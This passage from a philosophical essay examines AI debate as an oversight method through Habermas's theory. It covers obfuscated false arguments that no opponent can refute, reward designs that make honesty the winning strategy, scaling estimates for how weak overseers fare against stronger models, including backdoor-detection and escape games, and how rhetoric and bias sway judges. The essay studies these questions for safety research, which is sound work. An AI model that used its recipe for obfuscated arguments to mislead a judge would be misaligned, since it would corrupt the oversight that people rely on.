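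An opponent who knows as much as the speaker can also help by questioning statements that the judge would not have known to question. This goes some way towards the "effective equality of chances" that McCarthy described. But it only works if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge recognises it when the opponent points it out.

### When assessment gives way to trust

Suppose a judge cannot tell a sound argument about some subject from a convincing imitation, so either would persuade the judge equally. If the argument happens to be sound, the judge reaches the right answer, but not because the argument was sound. On this view, an argument persuades someone on its merits only if that person can assess it, and accepting a claim without being able to assess the argument for it means trusting whoever makes it.

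Habermas's account of speech supports this view. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on him, a speaker implicitly guarantees that they could give good reasons for what they say, and the hearer is free to answer yes or no. But the guarantee protects hearers only if they can tell whether the speaker has honoured it. A judge who cannot follow the mathematics is free to reject a mathematical claim but has no mathematical grounds for accepting or rejecting it.

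Relying on trust can be rational, since people learn most of what they know about history, medicine and distant places from others. Philosophers disagree about what entitles people to believe what others tell them. David Hume thought they need evidence that reports of a given kind are usually reliable, while Thomas Reid thought they may believe a report unless they have a reason not to. A debate with assigned sides gives the judge such a reason, because neither debater chose which answer to defend.

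John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, without knowing what the expert's reasons are. In 2001, Alvin Goldman asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, a problem close to the one a debate judge faces. He considered as evidence the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias and track records. If the debaters are two copies of one model with the same incentive to win, they have the same credentials, biases and track record. The judge usually has no other expert to ask either, so only the arguments are left as evidence for choosing between them.

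Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow the arguments might still notice which expert answers objections better. But a skilled debater may be able to seem better at this whichever side it argues. A judge who can't assess the arguments therefore has less to go on than a layperson choosing between two human experts. But in debates where the critic is allowed to agree with the proposer, that agreement can itself be evidence.

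In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman said he hoped debate would let people trace any answer they rely on from a system back to something a human fully understood, without deferring much to the model. Achieving this demanding aim would resolve the worry about trust, if arguments of the right kind were always available.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

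In the earlier example about counting primes, Bob could defeat Alice because he knew at every split which half contained her error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), written after tests with human debaters and judges, describes obfuscated arguments, which a debater can't defeat this way. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

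One illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test tells both debaters that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far more computation than either has. Alice nevertheless argues that the number is prime. She claims that it has no factor in the lower half of the range where the smaller factor must lie, and none in the upper half. One claim is false, but Bob cannot tell which, so he guesses, and Alice splits the half he chose. After thirty splits, the chance that he has guessed right every time is about one in a billion, so the one small claim that the judge then checks is almost certainly true.

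Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate. Bob might convince the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. The physics questions in their experiments offered no such clue. For every question they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string, they could construct dishonest arguments that they saw no way to distinguish from honest ones.

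The recipe does not require the debater to know much. Someone defending a wrong answer chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They support that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. After many steps, the debater is either defending something true or relying on many false claims that the opponent has not identified. The evidence consists of worked examples, so it shows that people can build such arguments but not how often trained models would.

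An opponent is useful because its failure to find a flaw is evidence that an argument is sound, and these arguments weaken that evidence. Suppose the judge starts out 50% sure that an argument is sound, and the opponent would find a flaw, if there were one, 90% of the time. When the opponent finds nothing, the judge can be 91% sure that the argument is sound. If the opponent would find only 5% of flaws, the judge should be only 51% sure. The judge may not be able to tell from the debate which case applies.

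Barnes and Christiano trace part of the problem to how experts know things. An expert may be justified in being 90% sure of an answer because of long experience and concepts that a layperson lacks. When the expert rewrites the argument in steps that a layperson can check, it can become so long that the expert is no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it. This is a reason to doubt that experts and laypeople can always reason together.

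Habermas's conditions do not easily rule out an obfuscated debate, in which Bob cannot find the mistake in Alice's argument. Cooke's introduction to Habermas's *On the Pragmatics of Communication* lists the assumption that nobody has knowingly suppressed a relevant argument. Bob does not violate it, because he would point out the mistake if he knew where it was. Alice is insincere, but so is any debater who knowingly defends a wrong answer. Both sides have also had equal chances to speak.

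### Rewarding a debater for admitting uncertainty

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version of debate in which an honest debater can win without finding the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it. The other, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. When the claims are small enough, a person judges one directly. The prover's reward in that last round is:

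reward = *c* × (*v* − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimator's probability, and *v* is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The value of *c* is 1 if the prover says the probability is too low, −1 if it says too high, and 0 if it accepts the probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, a similar formula rewards the prover for predicting how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its previous ones.

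An argument might have ten steps that must all be true for its conclusion to hold, with exactly one false step that neither model can identify. In the original game, the opponent would have to pick out the false step and would usually fail. The estimator can instead give each step a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance, since one step must be wrong. If the prover picks a step and challenges 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing from the obfuscation.

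The same ten-step structure can make things harder for an honest prover. Suppose all ten steps are true, and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities as before. It has denied a true conclusion while being wrong by only 0.1 about each step. If each step divides into ten more, the error at each step can be even smaller. Denying a true conclusion is harder when the conclusion needs only six of ten pieces of evidence and all ten are sound. The estimator then has to say that at least five pieces are false, which puts its probabilities off by an average of 0.5.

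The table shows how small the average error per subclaim can be when a lying estimator keeps its probabilities consistent and every claim divides the same way.

| Levels of subclaims | All ten must be true | Any six of ten are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.125 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues capture this difference with a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. In the example, ρ is 10 if all ten steps must be true and 2 if six are enough. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, the first kind of argument needs about 1,000 debates and the second about 8. A method that picked one of the ten subclaims at random at each level would also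 need about 1,000.

Under the main theorem, if an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer every question that comes up in it, its average reward is at least a fixed minimum against any estimator, however powerful. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator with somewhat more computing power can also keep the prover's average reward close to or below that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that can give stable arguments therefore does best by answering correctly.

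The limit on dishonest provers holds even when their arguments are unstable or obfuscated. The drawback is that an honest prover may also lose if its only argument depends delicately on every step, as many mathematical proofs do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use proof-checking software such as Lean for mathematical claims and the new protocol for claims that rest on several pieces of evidence.

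The theorem also assumes that the person in the last round judges correctly, so it offers no protection against a misleading presentation of the final claim. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, the formula contains a factor of about a billion, so practical splits would have to be smaller than the one in the example. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists by constructing it from the correct answers, whereas a developer would have to find one by training. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem that came from the definition of stability.

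Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not claim that the judge can always tell which debater is right. A user of the trained model would have a reason to trust the training, but might have no way to assess the argument for a particular answer.

### What happens as the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how well a weaker model can oversee a much stronger one. The researchers measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes between models' answers. A 400-point lead means people should prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. They fitted lines relating these ratings to success in four games, then calculated the chance of successful oversight across a 400-point gap. Their calculation allows a chain of intermediate models, each checking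 the next, and every check has to succeed.

Estimated success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. These figures are not directly comparable, because random players almost never win the other games, while a judge who guesses between two answers in a debate is right half the time. Debate's estimated success was only 1.7 percentage points above guessing, and it falls towards 50% as the gap widens.

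The figure is an extrapolation. The models that took part in the debates had ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. All the judges were models, and the researchers used only 20 questions from each of four collections. Stronger debaters also had little more success than weaker ones, so the low figure probably has more to do with a weak judge than with strong debaters. A judge who is right half the time has learned nothing useful from the debates, but they have not led the judge to wrong answers more often than right ones.

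No comparable curve exists for people. The strongest debater that human judges faced in these experiments was Claude Opus 4.5, used by Carro and colleagues. The best models of December 2026 surpass it. Stronger debaters might find flaws that Claude Opus 4.5 would miss, or build arguments whose flaws are harder to find. The human results do not show which effect would be larger.

### How far each argument holds

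A gap in knowledge or ability is not coercion in itself. If it were, teaching and useful expert advice would be coercive too. Whether the gap makes a debate coercive depends on whether the judge can check the point that decides it. Verified quotations often make this possible when the judge lacks information, and a good sequence of objections can do the same when the judge could not have reasoned through the whole problem. Either way, the judge can be far weaker than the debaters and still decide for a reason.

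A gap between the debaters is more damaging than a gap between debater and judge, because the judge relies on each debater's opponent to notice what the judge would miss. Equal word limits do not help much if one side cannot find the important objection. On a strict reading of "effective equality of chances", such a debate would fail Habermas's conditions, even though nobody has silenced anyone.

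The argument from trust is right that access to reasons is not enough, but it goes too far if it treats all trust as coercion. A judge who cannot assess an argument may still know how often debates of that kind have led to correct verdicts. Accepting the answer on that basis is reasonable, just as it can be reasonable to defer to a model that is usually right. But the judge is then relying on the procedure's record, not on the unforced force of the better argument. That record would have to come from questions with known answers, and it might not carry over to harder ones.

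Trust becomes a kind of hidden coercion when a judge merely accepts an argument but the debater leads the judge to believe they have assessed it. For example, a judge might check several steps of an obfuscated argument, find them sound, hear no specific objection, and conclude that the whole argument is sound, although those steps give almost no reason to believe the conclusion. Nobody has to intend this, since training could reward a model for such arguments even if the model doesn't plan to deceive anyone.

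Reliance on trust is also harder to defend for questions of value. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) limits its sketch of a safety case based on debate to conceptual and empirical questions in AI research, and excludes questions that involve value judgements. Habermas raised a related concern in his early work, where he criticised politics in which small groups of experts manage public affairs and citizens no longer decide how they want to live. People can trust a reliable expert to tell them whether a bridge will hold, but if they also defer to the expert on whether to build it, they give up a decision that was partly theirs.

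For factual questions, a developer could ask judges to mark which steps they checked and which they accepted on trust, and let them answer that they cannot tell. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments short or robust enough for debate to verify. If they are right, judges who are honest about what they understood would often have to give that answer.

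## Whether rhetorical skill and judge bias are hidden coercion

A judge can follow every step of two arguments and still choose the one that is longer or more confidently worded. The experiment with detective stories suggests that length and confident wording do shift human verdicts. This influence is not necessarily hidden coercion, since good teachers also choose their words to suit the listener, and few people would call that coercion.

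### Three tests

Under what may be called the concealment test, an influence is coercive if someone intends it and hides the intention. This is the only one of the three tests that Habermas stated himself, as his definition of manipulation. Gross (2010) quotes the definition in *Systematically Distorted Communication* and contrasts manipulation with self-deception.

Under the noticing test, an influence is coercive if it would stop working once the judge noticed it. The test adapts Habermas's account of aims that a speaker cannot declare and extends it to effects that nobody intends. Under the equal-access test, an influence is coercive if only one side can use it. This test is based on Habermas's symmetry conditions, but he did not apply them to tactics such as jargon.

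Habermas thought coercion could occur without a culprit, as the case of the self-deceived mechanic showed. One of Gross's examples is American physicians whose prescribing reflects drug companies' promotions, though they do not acknowledge the influence. The concealment test would clear them, because they are not hiding anything they know.

Trained debaters are harder still to classify. A model may write at length only because long texts won during training. It may have no intention to conceal, and it may also lack the beliefs about its own aims that self-deception seems to require. The noticing test is practical because researchers can apply it to the judge without first settling what goes on in the model.

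### Five influences on a verdict

The table applies the tests to a debate on a factual question in which both sides have the same word limit.

| Influence | Does someone intend and conceal it? | Would it lapse if the judge noticed it? | Is it open equally to both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear summary | Intended, but not concealed | No | Yes |
| Jargon that adds nothing | Often, because admitting its purpose would defeat it | Probably | Yes |
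| Sheer length | Sometimes: the judge can see the length but not the motive | It should, if the extra text adds nothing | Yes, up to the word limit |
| Speaking order | No, unless someone picks the order to favour an answer | Unclear | No, within a single debate |
| Judge's prior belief | No, though a debater can play on it | Often not, because the judge takes it for knowledge | No, it helps the side that agrees with it |

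The clear summary passes every test. A debater could announce that they are simplifying the case to help the judge follow it, and the summary would help just as much. But if the summary leaves out an inconvenient passage, the debater is concealing something, and the judge would trust it less on finding out. Jargon, too, is only sometimes coercive. A doctor who says "anticoagulant" is being precise, and the word is just as persuasive after someone explains it.

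The noticing test can mean two different things, a flaw that isn't visible in the table. On one reading, it depends on what judges actually do when they notice an influence. The test then sometimes condemns good arguments, because people can overreact. Listeners who become more critical once they know about an AI, like those in de Wynter and Yuan's experiment, may discount a sound argument merely because of who wrote it. The test may also fail to condemn a bias that persists after judges notice it. Someone who knows that two lines in an optical illusion are equally long still sees one as longer, and a judge who has heard about the advantage of speaking first may still favour the first speaker.

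Alternatively, the test may be whether a judge who noticed the influence would accept it as a reason. Speaking order clearly fails, because nobody thinks a claim is truer for having come first. A prior belief passes if the judge has evidence for it, but not if they merely find it comfortable. This version comes closer to what Habermas meant by the better argument, but an experiment alone can't show whether an influence passes, because somebody has to decide what counts as a reason.

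### Where the tests disagree

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to decide who speaks first, and the first speaker wins because they spoke first. Nobody intended that result or hid anything, so this isn't coercion under the concealment test. It is a fault under the equal-access test, since one debater had an advantage that the other could not use. Over many debates, the coin evens out the advantage, which may be enough for a developer who is training a model but doesn't help a person who acts on a single verdict.

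It seems best to call this an unfair procedure and to keep the word "coercion" for cases in which someone, or a training process, exploits the unfairness. For example, a developer would be manipulating the judge if they knew that first speakers win more often and always gave the first turn to the answer the company preferred.

A tactic can also pass the equal-access test and still help the debater with the false answer. Suppose judges of plain debates are right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Both debaters then start writing in dense jargon. Neither looks more expert, but the judge can follow less of the evidence, and the logarithm of the odds falls by half. The odds are now 2 to 1, so judges are right 67% of the time, and the debater with the false answer wins 33% of debates instead of 20%.

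The same test can wrongly classify good evidence as coercion. If a story contains one decisive passage, only the debater with the correct answer can use it, yet nobody would call quoting it coercive. The test therefore makes sense only for influences that are not reasons, and it can't identify which influences those are. Once someone has separated reasons from other influences, the test is still a useful rule for designing debates.

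### The strict reading

On the strictest reading of Habermas, anything other than argument that moves a judge is a kind of coercion. Abizadeh (2007), in *On the philosophy/rhetoric binaries*, reconstructs how Habermas's theory leads to this view. Habermas treats communicative language as speech that aims at reaching understanding, and associates any further effect on the hearer with strategic action. Rhetoric aims to persuade, which goes beyond making oneself understood, so it looks strategic, and communicative speech would have to do without it.

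Habermas later allowed speakers to seek such effects as long as they put understanding first. Abizadeh replies that this condition still excludes rhetoric, because persuasion is its whole purpose and cannot be secondary. He also quotes Habermas's remark that people discussing what is right do not "give in to their affects", which suggests that emotion is excluded too.

The argument is too broad. Someone who lays out a geometrical proof also wants to persuade, and no one would call the proof coercive. In Habermas's own account, an assertion succeeds fully when the hearer accepts it as true, so wanting acceptance cannot make speech strategic. That depends on how the speaker tries to get it. Martin Plot, another critic, objects more generally to the sharp division between strategic and communicative action and argues that the two intertwine in politics.

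Abizadeh doubts that speech without rhetoric could move anyone, an objection he traces to Cicero, who held that wisdom without eloquence achieves nothing. If feeling helps make reasons effective, a discussion without feeling would also lose its power to motivate. Habermas later wrote of only a "weak force of rational motivation", which Abizadeh takes as a partial admission.

The objection is less damaging for a debate judge than for a citizen, because a judge only has to name the answer with the better support, while a citizen may need to be moved to vote, pay taxes or make sacrifices for strangers. But a vivid example can still help a judge by holding their attention long enough for them to grasp a difficult point. A strict ban on rhetoric would also be impossible to apply, because a debater has to choose which point to put first and which words to use.

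### Rhetoric as a way of being heard

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) thought that efforts to exclude rhetoric are themselves harmful. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, explains that Young distinguished external exclusion, in which people are absent from a discussion, from internal exclusion, in which they are present but nobody takes them seriously. Even when people have an equal right to speak, others may discount what they say because of their accent, anger or way of telling a story.

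Young gave three reasons for allowing rhetoric. A calm and neutral tone is often a rhetorical device too, and can make self-interest look like reason. Rules against rhetoric tend to silence people who speak differently, who have mostly had less power. Rhetoric can also help people understand one another, because speakers who want to reach a particular audience have to think about its needs. In a section on greeting in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she argued that speakers should "explicitly acknowledge the others whom they aim to persuade."

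Scudder (2015) groups Young with Lynn Sanders, who also argued that admitting only rational argument favours those already in power, and with John Dryzek, who wrote that such argument can be "coercive and exclusive."

A language model can write in almost any manner, so a ban on rhetoric would not silence an AI debater as it might a person. Young's argument applies more strongly to the human judges. Khan and colleagues chose judges partly by how well they explained their decisions, which may have excluded sound judges who wrote awkwardly. A jury that weighs its members' written reasons could undervalue such people too.

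Chambers accepts Young's defence but thinks the debate about passion misses the main danger. Chambers's *Rhetoric and the Public Sphere* takes its central charge against rhetoric from Plato, who objects that it is one-sided speech by someone who does not want an answer. In the *Republic*, Thrasymachus delivers a long speech and tries to leave, like a bath attendant who has emptied his bucket over everyone's ears. The others make him stay and defend what he said.

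Chambers calls speech "plebiscitary" if the speaker puts winning support ahead of the merits of the case, and "deliberative" if it makes listeners think. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is deliberative in this sense, although it is passionate and nobody in the crowd could reply. Plebiscitary speech can be calm, as in the "crafted talk" of American politicians who use opinion research to find the words that will trigger a favourable reaction.

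Some AI debaters work in much the same way. Those of Khan and colleagues, for example, submitted whichever version of an argument seemed most likely to win. By Chambers's definition, any debater rewarded only for winning is a plebiscitary speaker. But a debate also includes an opponent who answers, which Thrasymachus tried to escape. In debates, choosing arguments this way even made model judges more accurate.

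Chambers's distinction therefore shifts attention from a debater's manner to whether anyone can make the debater justify it. Giving the opponent room to say "that term means only that the witness was late" might do this, as might letting the judge demand a direct answer. Banning emotional words would not make the debater justify anything.

Habermas came to accept that much political communication passes from a few speakers to a large audience. Chambers quotes a 2006 article in which Habermas wrote that this imbalance does not make his model of deliberation inapplicable. He had in mind a whole society, in which the audience can also talk among themselves and answer back elsewhere. A judge who reads alone can do neither, but AI debate does not fall outside Habermas's theory just because judges mostly listen.

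### Power over what counts as a better argument

A more radical objection is that power shapes people's sense of what a good argument is, so the better argument cannot be a neutral alternative to power. Critics who argue this follow the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984), who studied how institutions such as prisons and clinics shape what people accept as knowledge. Foucault and Habermas considered holding a formal debate, but Foucault died before it could take place, and their followers have continued the dispute.

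Nancy Fraser, an American philosopher, agrees with part of this criticism. In her 1990 essay "Rethinking the Public Sphere", she argued that people cannot simply set aside differences in status when they talk, because manners and ways of speaking bring those differences into the discussion. But she thought Foucault's work combined real insight into power with "normative confusions", because describing how power operates is not enough to determine which uses of it to resist.

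The philosopher Amy Allen argues that Habermas's later political theory takes the tension between reason and power seriously at first, but then resolves it by imagining a reason free of the power relations found in every real society. She does not conclude that people must choose between Habermas and Foucault. According to a review of her book *The Politics of Our Selves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks their dispute rests mainly on misunderstanding, and she looks for an idea of autonomy that is compatible with a full account of power.

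In an AI debate, a developer chooses the question, the possible answers, the judge's instructions and the kinds of evidence that count. A rule that judges should trust only verified quotations works well for questions about a short story. But if the question were whether a warehouse is safe, and the company had written records while the workers mostly had memories, the same rule would favour the company before the debate began. This would be true even if both debaters followed the rule scrupulously and the judge felt no pressure.

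A follower of Habermas can reply that this complaint is itself an argument. Someone who objects that the rule distorts the verdict expects others to see that it does, and needs to distinguish a better argument from a merely favoured one. More broadly, Habermas thought that critics who equate reason with domination had mistaken technical control for the whole of reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*. A defence of Habermas in The Point adds that equality and dignity are still worth pursuing even though no society has fully achieved them.

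These replies show that critics cannot do without the standard, but not that the standards in use are good. For that, Habermas relies on people being able to challenge them. Chambers describes Habermas's public sphere as deliberately "wild", with no fixed agenda, so that new claims can emerge and people can expose overlooked injustices. An AI debate has a fixed agenda by design. A debater for the workers cannot change the quotation rule and may lose by spending words contesting it. The Habermasian reply therefore works better for public discussion than for an AI debate, unless the developer publishes the rules and lets outsiders contest them.

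Rainer Forst, a German philosopher also in the Frankfurt School tradition, rejects the idea that power and reasons are opposites. In *Noumenal Power*, Forst (2014) places power in the space of reasons, where people justify what they think and do. *Is power noumenal in nature* quotes his definition of power over another agent as the capacity to motivate that agent to think or act in a way it otherwise would not have. For example, an employer's threat works only if the employee sees it as a reason to obey.

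On Forst's account, an honest debater who finds the decisive passage has power over the judge, and so does a liar who invents one. He counts it as power even when people accept a justification for bad reasons, and says that the concept of power does not contain the criteria for telling good justifications from bad. His theory therefore avoids confusing influence with coercion, but it does not determine whether a particular verdict was coerced. Forst also counts it as power when someone seals off the reasons available to others, which fairly describes a consultant who keeps the crucial passages from the judge.

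Speaking order fits Forst's account less well. Nobody gives the judge a reason to favour whoever spoke first, and there may be no agent who exercises the power. In *Noumenal Power. Reply to Critics*, Forst acknowledges that he needs to explain better how his view relates to the unconscious and structural forms of power that critics have raised. He could perhaps say that the first speaker supplies the story into which the judge fits every later fact, which turns those facts into reasons for one side. His theory would then cover the case if the advantage does arise this way, which nobody has established.

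### Persuasive models and communicative action

In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) applied Habermas's theory of communicative action directly to language models. They used discussions from before 2016 on ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, they can award its writer a "delta". The researchers kept 13,504 posts on social and political subjects, with 7,254 comments that they counted as having changed a mind.

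They asked three models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, to answer each post, telling them that they had "one chance to change my view." Automatic classifiers then looked for nine "social dimensions" in the texts, including knowledge, trust, status, support, similarity and conflict. The researchers adjusted for length, because longer texts are more likely to show any given dimension. They compared groups with an odds ratio:

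odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

Here *p* is the share of one group of comments that shows a dimension, and *q* is the share of the other group that does. For knowledge, the odds ratio between successful and unsuccessful human comments was 1.84. Dönmez and Falenska read this as successful comments being 84% more likely to convey knowledge, but it means their odds of doing so were 84% higher. If 20% of unsuccessful comments conveyed knowledge, about 32% of successful ones would. The odds of expressing similarity, such as a shared outlook, were 58% higher in successful comments.

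Nearly all of the models' replies expressed trust, often with an opening such as "I understand your perspective", while trust was among the rarest dimensions in successful human comments. The models' odds of offering support were more than six times as high as those of successful human commenters. They were less likely to convey knowledge or similarity, the two dimensions most closely linked to success among people. GPT-3.5-turbo also tended to mirror the post it was answering more than successful human commenters did, for instance by responding to an appeal to similarity with another one.

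In a smaller test, crowdworkers read 100 posts, each with a successful human comment and a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo. Three people assessed each pair. In 83% of pairs, the majority thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. They also agreed with 92 of the model's replies, compared with 66 of the human comments.

This preference is striking, but the crowdworkers were guessing about someone else's mind. The human comments had changed the original posters' minds, and nobody had tested the model's replies on those posters. The human comments may also have been at a disadvantage. When a poster awarded a delta late in an exchange, the researchers counted all of the winning commenter's earlier comments in that thread as successful, so some of them may have been hard to follow alone. The crowdworkers' preference was about the same whether the texts relied on trust or on knowledge,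 the dimensions that Dönmez and Falenska had singled out, so the experiment does not show that expressions of trust won them over.

A 2026 version of the work calls the mirroring "sycophantic". The word usually describes a model that endorses a user's mistaken belief, but these replies all argued against the user's opinion. They may still have flattered the user, but matching someone's style of appeal is not necessarily flattery.

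The link to Habermas is also weaker than it appears. He distinguished communicative from strategic action by the participants' attitude, but a classifier processes only their words. A swindler who hasn't listened can still write "I understand your perspective." The instruction also gave the models a strategic goal, which was to change a view rather than find out who was right. The researchers measured how far the models adopt the outward signs of mutual understanding. This is still worth knowing, because a judge might mistake those signs for actual understanding.

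Young would want a debater to acknowledge the judge, and this phrase seems to do so. But it does poorly on the noticing test, because a reader who learns that a model opens nearly every reply this way has no reason to think it considered their view in particular. A debater that accurately restated the judge's doubt before answering it would also acknowledge the judge, and the judge could check that the debater had understood.

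### Whether only accuracy matters

Someone who builds AI systems might find all of this beside the point, because the purpose of supervision is to get correct verdicts. They would prefer judges who are right 95% of the time, even if pleasant phrasing persuaded them, to judges who are right 55% of the time after a perfectly fair discussion. Liu and colleagues reason partly in this way. They regard rhetorical tactics as a threat because such tactics weaken the connection between winning a debate and being correct.

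The objection is strong when a developer can measure accuracy on the kind of question that matters, because there is then little reason to ask whether agreement was reached without coercion. In the Google DeepMind experiment on competition mathematics, the critic's manner was often poor, but the generator learned to solve more problems, and the researchers could confirm this by checking the answers.

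But developers want debate mainly for questions that nobody can yet answer, so they have to infer judges' accuracy on those questions from their accuracy on questions with known answers. Whether that inference holds depends on why the judges were right. Two debate formats might each produce 85% accuracy on test questions, with judges in the first relying on quotations they can check and judges in the second relying on tone, which works because the models sound hesitant when they defend something false. If further training removes the hesitation, accuracy stays near 85% in the first format but falls towards 50% in the second. Developers could not predict this difference from the test scores alone, but they could by examining what persuaded the judges.

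The danger is realistic, since some of the judges' success in the story experiments came from models being bad at lying. However, the concession in this reply is that good reasons are valued because they predict future accuracy, so a developer who found a better predictor could drop them.

Liu and colleagues suggest that judges might assess each side's evidence, logic and replies to objections before choosing a winner, much as some courts and debating competitions use checklists. They have not tested this in AI debates. If this step made no difference to accuracy, a developer who cared only about accuracy would drop it to save time, but a Habermasian would have a reason to keep it, because it leaves a record of the judge's reasons that other people can challenge.

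Kant, whom Chambers quotes, complained that rhetoric wins people over "before they can judge" and so takes away their freedom. A paid judge whose verdicts serve only as training data may lose little if a long text sways them. Someone using a debate to decide whether to have an operation has more at stake, even if the answer is correct, because the decision was supposed to be theirs.

### Questions without an answer key

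The objection that only accuracy matters seems to fail completely on questions of value. There is no answer key for whether a city should spend its money on a hospital or a school, so defenders of the ideal can say that the quality of the process is all anyone can check.

That goes slightly too far. Most disputes about values include factual claims that people can check, such as how many patients the hospital would treat. But much of what remains does concern the process, and some of it can be measured. A researcher could show the same debates to two large panels of judges, with the speaking order reversed for one panel. If the panels' majorities disagree on 30% of questions, more than chance would explain, speaking order decided those verdicts.

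On factual questions, this also limits how accurate the panels can have been, even without an answer key. Whenever the two panels choose opposite answers, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of questions, their average accuracy cannot exceed

0.70 × 100% + 0.30 × 50% = 85%

Passing such a test does not prove that the verdicts rest on good reasons, because panels that never disagree may share a bias unrelated to order. As another check, researchers could apply the noticing test by telling judges afterwards what had probably influenced them and asking whether they still stood by their verdicts.

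"Value questions" also covers two kinds of question that Habermas treated differently, as Abizadeh explains. Moral questions, such as whether a hospital may ration treatment by age, are about justice, and in principle people can settle them by finding what serves everyone's interests. Questions about the good life depend on a particular person's or community's way of living. Whether a woman should give up her job to care for her father is mostly a question of this second kind, at least for her.

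This changes how the tests apply to a judge's prior belief. On a factual question, a conviction without evidence is a bias. But when the woman considers her father's care, the right answer for her depends partly on her convictions about family. A debater who tried to neutralise them as bias would interfere with her judgement more than one who appealed to them. An appeal could still be manipulative, for example if the debater exaggerated her father's distress.

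On moral questions, one judge's verdict cannot replace the agreement of the people affected, however good the process. A debate about a rationing rule could still help patients, relatives and hospital staff by giving them the best case for each side before they discuss the rule themselves.
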